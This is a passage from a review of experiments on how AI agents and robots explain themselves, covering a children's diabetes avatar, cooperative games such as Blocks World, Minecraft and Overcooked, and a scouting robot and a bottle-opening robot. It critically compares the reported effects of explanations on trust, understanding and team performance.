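This does not necessarily contradict the result from the camp. A user who has just told the robot to clear the table already knows its high-level goal, and needs to hear that it can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. The goals at the camp were more specific, since each came from directly above the action in the tree. People's preferences may therefore depend more on what they don't yet know than on whether they are adults or children, or whether the explanation gives a goal or a belief.

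Wang and colleagues also found that people wanted explanations mainly when the robot surprised them. Each additional point on a five-point scale of surprise more than tripled the odds that they wanted one. The researchers therefore propose that the robot keep a list of the actions a user expects to follow one another. The robot would explain only actions that are not on the list, and then add them. This would keep it from repeating the same explanation to someone who uses it for months.

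### Preference and understanding

None of these three studies tested whether people understood the robot. The camp participants chose the explanation they felt helped them most, but they did not have to predict what the robot would do next. In the insulin experiments, people's feeling of understanding barely correlated with how well they predicted the agent's advice.

As a test, children at the camp could have been asked whether the robot would still give Jimmy the same advice after he had treated several hypos correctly. The belief-based explanation almost gives the answer, while a child who has heard only the goal has to work it out. A child could therefore prefer the goal-based explanation but answer this question better after hearing the belief-based one.

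Ratings also partly reflect how much people like the robot. In the survey by Kopecka and colleagues, people with a more positive attitude towards the robot gave higher ratings to every type of explanation, including those that only restated the action and so could not have taught them anything. Preferences can still show which information people feel they are missing and which explanations they might be willing to read.

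### Three months at home

The PAL researchers also measured what children did. In Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2019), *Evaluating Cognitive and Affective Intelligent Agent Explanations in a Long-Term Health-Support Application*, 48 Dutch and Italian children used the system for two and a half to three months. The children alternated between explanations with emotion words, explanations without them and no explanations, switching every week in the first phase and at every log-in during the second.

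An explanation without emotion words might begin "I want you to learn" and then name a goal, such as recognising high blood sugar. The version with emotion words began with a phrase like "It would make me happy if you learn". The researchers called the first kind cognitive and the second affective, but both are cognitive explanations under the PeCoX framework, which uses the term to cover emotions too. The software picked the goal at random from those the activity served and used ready-made emotional phrases. The experiment therefore tested emotional wording, not whether simulated emotions are good at selecting goals. Kaptein wanted to control the wording and also thought it was unclear which simulated emotions an explanation should mention and when.

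The clearest effect concerned suggested tasks, which the system offered only in the second phase. When children logged in, they saw a list of four tasks, and the avatar recommended the first one.

| Explanation of the recommendation | Recommendations followed (average per child) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 28 |
| Goal, without emotion words | 7% | 15 |
| Goal, with emotion words | 11% | 27 |

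The abstract of the 2019 paper states that children followed suggestions more often without explanations. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the comparison includes only 15 children, who differed widely. The three conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.037), but after correction for multiple comparisons, neither type of explanation differed significantly from no explanation or from the other type. When the researchers then combined the two types, the difference between 23 percent without explanations and 9 percent with them was significant (p = 0.011).

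Explanations had no significant effect on how many quiz questions children answered in a row or how often they asked for another tip. In these activities, the avatar explained itself unprompted only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise, children could tap a question mark to get an explanation, but they rarely did.

Kaptein suggests that children may not have read the longer messages and so picked tasks more or less at random. This does not fit the numbers well, because a child who always picked one of the four tasks at random would follow the recommendation 25 percent of the time. That is close to the rate without explanations, but the rates with explanations were much lower. This suggests that children avoided the recommended task or closed the list, which also counted as not following the recommendation. Longer messages might have made them close the list more often.

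Children may also have read the explanation and decided they already knew what the task would teach. If they were right, the explanation helped them choose better, even though the researchers had expected explanations to make children follow the suggestions more often. Or children may have become stubborn when the avatar told them what it wanted them to learn. The researchers could not ask the children why they chose a task, and Kaptein recommends that future studies do so.

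The experiment did not test whether explanations helped children learn about diabetes. In the project's first round of tests, children knew more about the disease after using PAL, but the designers added explanations only in the second round.

### When an explanation is worse than none

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compares the PAL result with a similar one among adults. Winikoff's software also takes explanations from a tree of goals, but it can include several goals, beliefs and preferences at once. One example is an agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation has six parts:

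- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, is not there.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation remain: it has its own card and prefers to use it.

In an online experiment, 104 people read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and were given full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust was half a point higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw a full one. Winikoff suspects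 that the full explanations were too long or complicated. The experiment does not directly replicate the PAL result, because its participants gave opinions about imaginary systems, while the children decided what to do.

People did not always prefer the explanations that produced more trust. When participants saw both types side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one of the situations where they preferred the full explanation, the robot turned a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot had not tossed the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Participants may never have expected the robot to toss it, so Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

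## Block delivery and Minecraft: an agent as a teammate

A child who ignores a robot's suggestion can pick another task. Teammates have less freedom, because one member's actions can delay another's work or make it pointless. Knowing an agent's goals and beliefs could therefore matter more in a team. Researchers have tested this mainly with cooperative computer games, where they can measure how fast or how well a team performs.

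### Shared mental models and the cost of reading

Team members are interdependent when one of them cannot start or finish a sub-task without another. For example, a player building a house has to wait if nobody has fetched planks. If two players fetch the same planks, one has wasted a trip. To avoid these problems, each has to anticipate what the other will do.

People use mental models, their internal pictures of how something works, to anticipate what will happen. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) summarises the theory of shared mental models, according to which teams coordinate better when their members understand the work, the environment and each other in compatible ways. Members don't all have to know the same things. For example, a builder doesn't need to know where to find stone if she knows that her teammate does.

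*Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons why explanations should help. People who know an agent's plans can adapt their own, and people who understand its reasons may trust it more and so use what it tells them. Explanations should be especially useful with agents, because people initially know less about an agent's abilities than about another human's.

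But explanations can improve understanding and still slow a team down, because they take time to read. A player often has to read and act at once, while someone who receives medical advice can usually stop to read the explanation. Suppose that explanations add two seconds of reading to each of 60 messages, and that the player cannot act while reading. The team then loses two minutes. If searching a room that a teammate has just searched wastes 30 seconds, the explanations have to prevent more than four such searches to make the team faster.

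### Blocks World for Teams

In the game Blocks World for Teams, players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them to a drop zone in a set order, as fast as possible. They cannot see each other, and they see the blocks in a room only while they are inside it. Each can carry one block at a time. Without coordination, two players may search the same room or fetch the same colour, so they send each other messages.

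Harbers and colleagues wrote a belief-desire-intention agent for this game. If the agent knew where to find a block that the team needed, it adopted the goal of delivering that block. Otherwise, it went to the next room that nobody had checked or was checking. When its human partner said he would deliver a block, the agent moved on to the next colour in the sequence.

The agent always reported what it saw and did, for example that it was going to a certain room. In the version with explanations, it also gave its goal, for example that it was going to Room B3 to search for an orange block. Both versions sent updates equally often. Sixteen people played once with each version, and half of them started with the one that gave explanations.

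| Outcome | With goals | Without goals |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion time | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| The team performed effectively (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| People who wanted more information | 1 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Of the three ratings, only the one for understanding what the agent was doing differed significantly. Oddly, stating the agent's goals did not clearly improve people's ratings of how well they understood its reasons. Perhaps a goal is useful in this game mainly because it shows what comes next. An agent that enters a room to search may leave empty-handed, while one that enters to collect a green block will soon be at the drop zone. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the agent, as nobody had to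 predict its next move.

Team times varied widely, so the margin of error on the three-second difference is roughly 80 seconds either way. Explanations could have made teams more than 10 percent faster or slower without the experiment detecting it.

Harbers and colleagues suggest five reasons why the teams with explanations were no faster:

- **Reading time.** Players may have lost as much time reading as they gained from better coordination.
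- **Correct assumptions.** Several players assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate. It did, so the explanations had no mistaken expectations to correct.
- **Noise.** Some players confused yellow with light green, and finding a block quickly was partly luck.
- **An easy task.** Players could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions.
- **Too little content.** The explanations gave only goals, and information about the agent's strategy might have helped more.

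The experiment cannot show which of these is right, but later experiments changed several of the conditions.

### Explaining requests to swap tasks

In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* (Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2022), one person worked with two agents that had different skills and sometimes refused to help, so the person could not assume they would cooperate. The team searched a damaged ship for faults in one task and carried out a simulated rescue mission in the other. On the ship, an agent called HAL was good at repairing the propulsion and energy systems, and one called SKY was good at repairing sensors and weapons.

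Team members could ask each other to take over a repair. An agent with nothing left to do accepted. Otherwise, the agent refused if the person asking was better at the repair, if the fault was too far away, or if the agent had many more tasks waiting than that person. Without an explanation, the person could not tell which reason applied and might wrongly conclude that the agent lacked the skill.

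In a preliminary test with five agents and no people, agents that knew each other's skills exactly and swapped tasks accordingly finished 46 percent faster in easy scenarios and 43 percent faster in difficult ones than agents with a fixed division of work. The test did not include agents with mistaken beliefs about each other, so it does not show how much of the gain depends on accurate knowledge.

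The main experiment had 44 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 36. Each did one task with agents that explained their requests and replies, and the other task with agents that did not. Afterwards, participants predicted whether an agent would request, accept or refuse a swap, and gave reasons. They scored higher after working with agents that explained themselves (0.74 out of 1, against 0.59). They also named more valid considerations in open questions (7.67 against 4.67) and mentioned workload about twice as often.

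Explanations did not significantly improve people's ability to choose the best agent for a task or the best task for an agent. People apparently learned when agents agree to swap, but did not learn more about who is good at what. The researchers nevertheless write in their discussion that explanations improved awareness of team members' competencies. As with the rules for insulin advice, the test that showed a benefit was the one closest to the content of the explanations.

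According to the paper's abstract, the better mental models did not lead to higher team performance. However, the only outcomes the paper reports for the human-agent teams are ratings of how fluent the collaboration was and how much mental effort it took. Fluency ratings did not differ. For effort, the results table shows a significant effect of explanations, but the text reports none. Schadd and colleagues therefore show that explanations can improve people's scores on tests of understanding when an agent's behaviour is less obvious, but they do not show whether teams then work faster.

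### A Minecraft teammate's decision tree

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) gave people much more than a goal. Their participants built a four-level house of 89 parts in Minecraft. The agent couldn't build, but it collected wood and stone, made tools and planks, and left what it didn't need in a shared chest.

Two small decision trees controlled the agent. One inferred what the player was doing, such as building or chopping wood, and the other used this to choose the agent's next action. Each tree reached one of four answers after two questions. To give a made-up example, a tree of this size might first check whether the player is building. If so, it checks whether the chest contains enough planks and then chooses between mining stone and chopping wood. If not, it uses a different question to choose between making an axe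 and making sticks. The tree for choosing actions had five versions, one for each phase of the work.

The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot study with 30 people. A foil tree only approximates the model it explains, but these trees were the program that chose the agent's actions, so the explanation could not misstate how the agent decided. Players saw one of three displays:

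- no explanation
- a status, which was a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- the decision tree itself, with the current path highlighted

In the first study, 48 people watched recordings of about ten minutes with each display. Every two minutes, the recording stopped and they answered questions. People were equally aware of what was happening in the game with all three displays. The status helped them understand the agent's decisions, and the tree helped more. Only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what the agent would do next or what would make it act differently.

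In the second study, 30 other people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, played the game themselves. They built the house alone, then three times with the agent, once with each display. The researchers told them that they were playing with three different agents, although only the display changed. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts based on how fast they had built alone.

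Novices finished faster with the status than with the tree or no explanation. The tree had produced the best understanding in the first study, but here it gave novices no advantage over having no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and were also slower when the display covered the agent's inference about them as well as its choice of action. Paleja and colleagues conclude that experts already had a good enough idea of what the agent would do, so paying attention to the display hindered them more than it helped.

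This conclusion fits the data, but the researchers found the two groups only after looking at the building times, and both groups are small. The two studies also involved different people, so the results cannot show whether the players who understood the agent best were the ones who benefited.

People's ratings of the agent did not reflect these differences in speed. Both novices and experts rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. A designer who relied on these ratings would choose the tree for everyone, although it helped neither group build faster.

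The results support two of the reasons suggested for the Blocks World findings: reading explanations seems to be a real burden, and explanations can help more when the task is harder. The results also count against the idea that players simply need more content, because the tree described the agent's whole strategy but helped novices less than a few words did. However, status messages describe what the agent is doing, not why, and in Blocks World even the group without explanations received that information. The Minecraft result may therefore show the value of status messages more than the value of reasons.

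### Teammates whose policy people can change

A player who can read an agent's decision tree can also edit it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, using Overcooked-AI, a game where two cooks make and serve as many soups as possible. This time the agents learned their policies (rules for choosing actions) through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The researchers then removed redundant branches, which left trees with only two or three end points.

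Fifty people played four rounds in each of two kitchens, in five groups of ten:

| Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|
| Tree | The player edited the tree |
| Tree | The agent retrained itself, and the player saw the new tree |
| Tree | The player saw the unchanged tree |
| Tree | The player saw nothing |
| Neural network | The player saw nothing |

Players who saw the unchanged tree had no measurable advantage over those who played with the same agent without seeing it. Players studied the tree between rounds, so reading time cannot explain this result. But the tree had so few end points that players may have been able to work out the agent's behaviour by watching it, and groups of ten are too small to reveal modest effects.

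In the kitchen where players could choose between working separately and sharing ingredients, people who edited the decision tree scored higher than those who only looked at it, and their scores improved from round to round. People familiar with decision trees improved more. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the cooks to pass things to each other, editing brought no significant gain.

The neural network generally did best, even though nobody could see how it worked. It had an advantage before any participant joined. With a simulated partner, it scored 403 points in the kitchen with the barrier, compared with 315 for the tree, and 295 in the second kitchen, compared with 171. The experiment therefore shows that the researchers could not yet train a readable agent to play as well, not that an opaque agent makes a better teammate. No group came near the 408 points that two simple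 programs reached in the second kitchen by sharing ingredients.

Four rounds are also a short time for people and an agent to get used to each other. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 empirical studies, found that researchers have concentrated on roles, coordination and shared mental models, and have paid much less attention to how teams improve over the long term.

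### Showing what the agent believes about the person

All these explanations describe the agent's own plans or rules. An agent can also show the person what it believes they are trying to do, which lets them notice a misunderstanding. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this in a game where a human worker walks to one of four stations. An AI agent, the fetcher, has to infer which station from the worker's movements and bring the right tool.

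The fetcher starts with equal probabilities for all stations. Whenever the worker moves away from a station, the fetcher multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all four to add up to 1. Suppose the stations are in the four corners and the worker takes a step to the right. The two stations on the left drop to about 2 percent each, and the two on the right rise to about 48 percent each. The fetcher then takes a step that is useful for both stations on the right, if there is one, or waits. If the worker next takes a step up, the station in the upper right rises to about 91 percent. Once a station passes 95 percent, the fetcher treats it as the goal.

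One group of participants always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could press a button to see them, and a third could not see them. The analysis included 279 people, who played four scenarios three times each. The number of steps (p = 0.965) and the time taken (p = 0.928) were almost the same in all groups. With so many participants and fixed scenarios, noise is a less convincing explanation for the missing effect than it was in Blocks World.

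According to the paper's subtitle, sharing these beliefs "boosts collaboration perception, not performance". The evidence that it improves perception is weak. Neither satisfaction scores (p = 0.11) nor workload differed significantly between the groups. The claim is based on answers to open questions, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Of the people who could not see the fetcher's beliefs, 36 percent expressed confusion about its behaviour, while 49 percent of those who always saw them described deliberate attempts to influence it. But 45 percent of those with the button complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive.

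Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have overloaded people at critical moments, though the workload ratings don't show this. The open answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many participants could infer the fetcher's beliefs from its movements, just as players of Blocks World could often infer the agent's reasons. Across all groups, 65 percent of participants recognised that the fetcher followed the worker's direction.

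Better predictions of an agent's actions can help when its behaviour is harder to read. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) describes earlier work by Wang et al. on Overcooked-AI, in which players coordinated better with an opaque agent when they were shown a separate model's predictions of its next actions.

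### When the agent does not do what it announced

Fernandes and Sardinha's own experiment shows that a true statement about an agent's intention can still mislead a teammate. Their agent, also built for Overcooked-AI, had learned to choose among 12 sub-tasks, such as placing an onion in a pot. It announced its current sub-task at moments that mattered for coordination, for example when the player was in its way. Of the 38 participants, 14 received no explanations, 14 read them and 10 heard them.

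Teams without explanations averaged 125 points, and teams with them averaged 114. Scores rose faster from session to session with explanations (by 9.3 points, against 4.6 without), but neither difference was statistically significant. Most participants were experienced gamers, so the lower average with explanations is consistent with the result for Minecraft experts. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until late in the experiment.

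People felt a weaker bond with the agent when it spoke its explanations. On a seven-point scale, those who heard explanations rated their bond 3.2 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who got none. One participant with a silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends."

The researchers suspect that speech made people expect the agent to do what it said it would. The agent chose its sub-task anew at every step of the game, so it could announce one sub-task and immediately switch to another. A participant who read the messages noticed this and began to watch what the agent did instead of what it said. A belief-desire-intention agent is better suited to such announcements because it commits to a plan.

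### Language models as teammates

Language models can discuss plans with a teammate in ordinary sentences, but this gives people more to read and write. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a version of Overcooked with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from that year. Teams performed worse when both sides could send messages than when only one side or neither could. Most participants found that messaging added to their burden.

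The researchers also varied whether the agent tried to infer its partner's intentions. When it did, performance did not change significantly, but people felt that they understood the agent better and that it understood them. They based these impressions more on its actions than on its messages.

Experiments suggest that the timing of an agent's messages matters. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) tested an agent that weighs its uncertain assumptions before deciding whether a message is worth sending. Twelve people worked with this agent, with one that sent a message before every physical action, and with one that never sent any. In interviews, they said that constant messages disrupted their work, while silence left them unsure of the agent's intentions and made it harder to trust.

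Explanations may be most welcome when something has gone wrong. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) tested a language-model companion in Minecraft. Players were more forgiving of failures when the agent gave a reason, such as missing cobblestone, and short explanations encouraged them to continue. Several players asked to see what the agent had stored in its memory so they could clear up misunderstandings.

Trust also depends on how competent the agent is. In a pilot study in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), five people worked with robots that did not know their human partners' goals. All five completed the task with robots that used a language model to plan, but only one did with a robot trained by reinforcement learning. Average trust was 84.9 and 81.1 for the two language-model versions and 57.1 for the other robot. Because the robots differed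 so much in competence, we can learn little from these scores about the effect of explanations.

Fluent language also does not guarantee that people and agents develop a common way of talking about their work. People who play repeated description games together usually settle on short expressions that both understand. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that two people do this, and so do two models, but a person and a model do not. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time, messages became about as short as those between two people, and accuracy was higher than with the standard version. Participants still rated human partners higher on every question.

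## Scouting and bottle-opening robots: explaining sensing and planning together

The agents in these games mostly had accurate information about their surroundings, so their explanations concerned goals and plans. A robot with imperfect sensors can also be wrong about what is in front of it. Its teammate may need a perceptual explanation to judge whether the robot has assessed the situation correctly, and a cognitive one to anticipate what it will do. Two research groups built robots that can provide both, one that scouts buildings for danger and one that opens medicine bottles.

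### How the scouting robot decides

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, had people search a foreign town with a simulated robot. The robot first scans each building with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then declares the building safe or dangerous. The person decides whether to wear protective gear, which takes about a minute to put on and take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear is fatal, and the team has to search the whole town again.

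The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when some relevant facts are hidden. The researchers wrote sentence templates for each of the model's six parts, and the software fills them in with current values. The last column of this table applies the distinction from the PeCoX framework, which appeared two years later.

| Part of the model | In the scouting mission | What the robot could say | Content |
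|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Declaring a building safe or dangerous | The doctor's office is safe. | Recommendation |
| States | Facts about the world, such as whether gunmen are inside | I am 67 percent sure of this. | Perceptual |
| Observations | What the sensors can report | My sensors found traces of chemicals. | Perceptual |
| Observation probabilities | How often each sensor is wrong | My camera misses gunmen 30 percent of the time. | Perceptual |
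| Transition probabilities | What is likely to happen after each action | Without gear, your risk of injury is 33 percent. | Cognitive |
| Rewards | The value of finishing the search, keeping the teammate healthy and saving time | Going in without gear is dangerous, but gear will slow you down a little. | Cognitive |

Because some states are hidden, the robot works with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 similar buildings contain gunmen. In the robot's model, the camera misses gunmen in 5 percent of the buildings that contain them and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. It would therefore show nobody in 10 of the 200 dangerous buildings and 760 of the 800 safe ones. If the camera shows nobody in the building being scouted, the robot's belief that gunmen are inside falls from 20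 percent to 10 ÷ 770, or 1.3 percent.

Then the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation. Suppose this happens in 80 percent of buildings with gunmen and 10 percent of those without. Then 8 of the 10 dangerous buildings and 76 of the 760 safe ones fit both observations, so the belief rises to 8 ÷ 84, or 9.5 percent.

The robot compares actions by their expected reward, which weights the reward of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose the model treats a fatal mistake as a loss of five minutes. Going in without gear then loses about 29 seconds on average (9.5 percent of 300 seconds), while putting on gear takes 60 seconds. So the robot declares the building safe, and can add that it is about 90 percent sure. If the conversation had been friendly, the robot would have been more than 99 percent sure.

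Suppose the camera is broken and never detects anyone, but the robot's model does not allow for this. The empty picture is then no evidence either way, and the suspicious conversation alone puts the risk at 160 ÷ 240, or 67 percent. The recommendation is wrong, but a teammate could notice two warning signs: the robot is less confident than usual, and its microphone and camera readings conflict.

### Which explanations exposed the robot's errors

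The experiment used a reliable robot that was always right and an unreliable one that sometimes declared a dangerous building safe because its camera was faulty. Each of the 202 online participants worked with one of the two robots on three missions of eight buildings. Some received only the robot's recommendation. Others also received a confidence value, the readings from the weapons sensor and camera, or the readings from all three sensors.

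With the reliable robot, explanations made no significant difference to trust, felt understanding, decisions or mission success. With the unreliable one, some of them helped a great deal:

| Outcome with the unreliable robot | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Feeling of understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
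| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

Three sensor readings and confidence values each led to significantly better results than two readings or no explanation on every measure except the share of recommendations followed, which did not differ significantly between groups. Three readings and confidence values did not differ significantly from each other.

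*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), which analyses part of the same data, reports that the robot was wrong in 16.7 percent of cases. Someone who always followed its advice would therefore have made about 83 percent of decisions correctly. People without explanations did worse than that, and people given confidence values or three readings did better.

Since there are only two options, these totals also indicate how often people followed right and wrong advice. Without explanations, they followed about 78 percent of the right recommendations and 57 percent of the wrong ones. With three readings, the figures were about 91 and 34 percent, and with confidence values about 96 and 28 percent. These are rough estimates because teams that had to start again saw some buildings more than once. People became better at telling right advice from wrong, whereas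 the explanations of insulin advice had mainly made people follow the agent more often.

Two sensor readings did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that a participant might learn from experience that the camera was faulty but still have no way to tell whether gunmen were inside, because the weapons sensor can't detect them. The microphone provided evidence of whether gunmen were there, and a confidence value did so indirectly by falling when the sensors disagreed.

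The task also suited confidence values unusually well. Gear always protects the wearer, so people who doubt the robot can stay safe by wearing gear, even if they can't assess the danger better themselves. In the income-prediction experiment, by contrast, people needed knowledge they may not have had to overrule the AI successfully.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers first tested two sensor readings against no explanation, and added the other two conditions after seeing little effect, so the most successful groups took part later than the groups they outperformed. The researchers also excluded 18 people for incomplete data, all from conditions with explanations, which may have left more diligent participants in those groups. The rise in mission success from 52 to 97 percent is probably too large for these problems to explain fully.

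The experiment provides little evidence about cognitive content, although the robot's software could produce it. Only the two-sensor messages included sentences about danger and delay, which come from the robot's rewards. The researchers removed the advice about gear from the new versions because it was redundant. Those versions therefore differed from the two-sensor messages in several ways, and no group received information about goals alone.

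### Knowing when the robot is wrong, but not why

*Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) later tested whether confidence values help people understand the robot's fault. In the experiment, 61 students at a US military school each completed eight missions of 15 buildings. The robot was wrong about three buildings in each mission and stated its confidence in half of the missions. After each mission, the students had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair.

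| Outcome | No explanation | Confidence value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Feeling of understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

All these differences were statistically significant. Confidence values made people feel they understood the robot better but made them worse at identifying what was wrong with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants used the confidence value to decide, without thinking about where the recommendation came from. Without the value, they had to learn from the robot's mistakes, and so tried to work out what caused them.

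Knowing when to doubt the robot may be enough for a teammate who only has to get through the mission, but a technician who has to repair the robot needs to know about the camera. Sensor readings might help the technician, but nobody tested this. The 2018 experiment did not include them, and the 2016 experiment measured understanding only by questionnaire.

People shown confidence values followed recommendations more often in the 2016 study and less often in the 2018 study, but made better decisions in both. In 2018, people without explanations followed nearly all of the wrong recommendations and about 86 percent of the right ones, by the same calculation as before. Those shown confidence values followed about a third of the wrong ones and 90 percent of the right ones.

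The researchers also varied whether the robot admitted its mistakes and promised to learn from them. This had no significant effect on any outcome, perhaps because participants met each version of the robot in only one mission and never saw it improve. A robot that looked like a dog received less trust than one that looked like a machine, but only in the first mission.

### What the trust ratings reflect

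Higher trust in an unreliable robot is not necessarily a bad sign. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) analysed data from 105 people who had worked with the unreliable robot. After the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with the share of correct decisions (0.538) than with the share of recommendations followed (0.275). People who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next right one trusted the robot most.

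Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend on people's understanding of when the robot is right. The correlation is not strong evidence for this, because the groups that received useful explanations both decided better and trusted the robot more. People may also give the robot credit for their own success.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, found some support for this second possibility. Everyone who worked with a given version of the scouting robot got the same sequence of right and wrong recommendations, so differences in their results came from their own choices. In data from two experiments, people who made more correct decisions rated the robot higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, even after the researchers controlled for the robot's version and how often people followed it. In the first experiment, a 10-percentage-point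 increase in correct decisions went with a rise of about 0.3 points in benevolence on a seven-point scale. The effect on ability ratings was not significant in that experiment, but only 78 people had answered all of those questions.

Gurney and colleagues also describe the second experiment, in which a later version of the robot used reinforcement learning to improve during a mission of 45 buildings. One group received no explanations. A second group was told which sensor reading had led to each recommendation. A third was also told what the robot had changed after a mistake, and whether it would give the same recommendation if it got the same readings again. The third group made significantly more correct decisions than the other two. It also followed the robot more often, apparently mainly when the robot advised going in without gear.

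This suggests that people who work with a learning robot need to know how it will respond to future readings, as well as what it has just detected. No group received only the information about learning, so the experiment does not show whether the sensor readings contributed to the benefit.

### How a robot learned to open medicine bottles

The scouting robot only had to move to the next building and give a recommendation, so its plans were simple. Opening a medicine bottle with a safety cap takes a sequence of actions, and a video does not show the force that unlocks the cap. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a two-armed robot this task from 64 demonstrations by people who wore a glove with force sensors. One bottle had no lock, one had a cap to push and twist, and one had a cap to pinch and twist. The robot combined two models.

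The symbolic planner treats actions as words and successful sequences as sentences. The software uses the demonstrations to work out a grammar, which contains the possible orders of actions and their probabilities. One sequence begins with approaching the bottle, grasping the cap, pushing, twisting and letting go. The planner keeps track of the whole task but has no touch data from the gripper.

The haptic model, which deals with touch, predicts the next action from forces. A gripper and a human hand produce very different measurements, so the model works in three steps:

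1. A neural network compresses the poses and forces of the human hand into eight numbers.
2. A second network converts the position and forces of the gripper into the same kind of eight numbers.
3. A third network uses these numbers and the current action to predict what a person would do next.

The robot chooses an action that fits both models. Suppose, as a simplified example, that after a grasp the grammar gives pushing a probability of 60 percent and pinching 40 percent, while the haptic model gives pushing 20 percent and pinching 70 percent. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.12 for pushing and 0.28 for pinching, so the robot pinches. If the grammar does not allow an action, the product is zero, whatever probability the haptic model gives that action. The actual algorithm compares whole sequences of actions this way.

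Edmonds and colleagues tested the robot 31 times on each of five bottles, two of which were new to it. The robot opened significantly more bottles with the haptic model and the planner combined than with either alone. On the bottle with the pinch lock, the haptic model did better than the planner.

### The robot's plan compared with its sense of touch

To find out which model gives better explanations, the researchers showed videos of the robot to 150 students, divided into five groups. Each student saw the robot open a bottle once and fail once. Four of the groups also saw an explanation. One group saw the plan panel, which showed the planner's sequence of actions as the robot carried it out. Another saw the touch panel, which showed the gripper in colours from green for no force to red for strong force. A third saw both panels, and a fourth read a short text at the end about why the robot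 had succeeded or failed. The researchers wrote this text themselves, based on the robot's plan.

Students then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to be able to open a medicine bottle. Afterwards, they watched a new attempt without explanations and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5 percent. The averages are in *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019):

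| Explanation | Trust (0 to 100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Plan panel | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Touch panel | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both panels | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The touch panel is a perceptual explanation. The plan panel is closer to a cognitive one because it shows what the robot intends to do, though it doesn't give a reason for each step. Edmonds and colleagues call the plan panel "mechanistic" and the touch panel "functional". The plan panel significantly raised both trust and prediction accuracy. The touch panel alone did neither, and adding it to the plan panel made almost no difference.

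The text summaries improved people's predictions of what the robot would do, but not their trust in it. The text group predicted significantly better than the group without explanations, and not significantly worse than the groups that saw the plan. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust and conclude that text summaries are not an effective way to gain it, but predicting what a robot will do is a test of understanding rather than trust.

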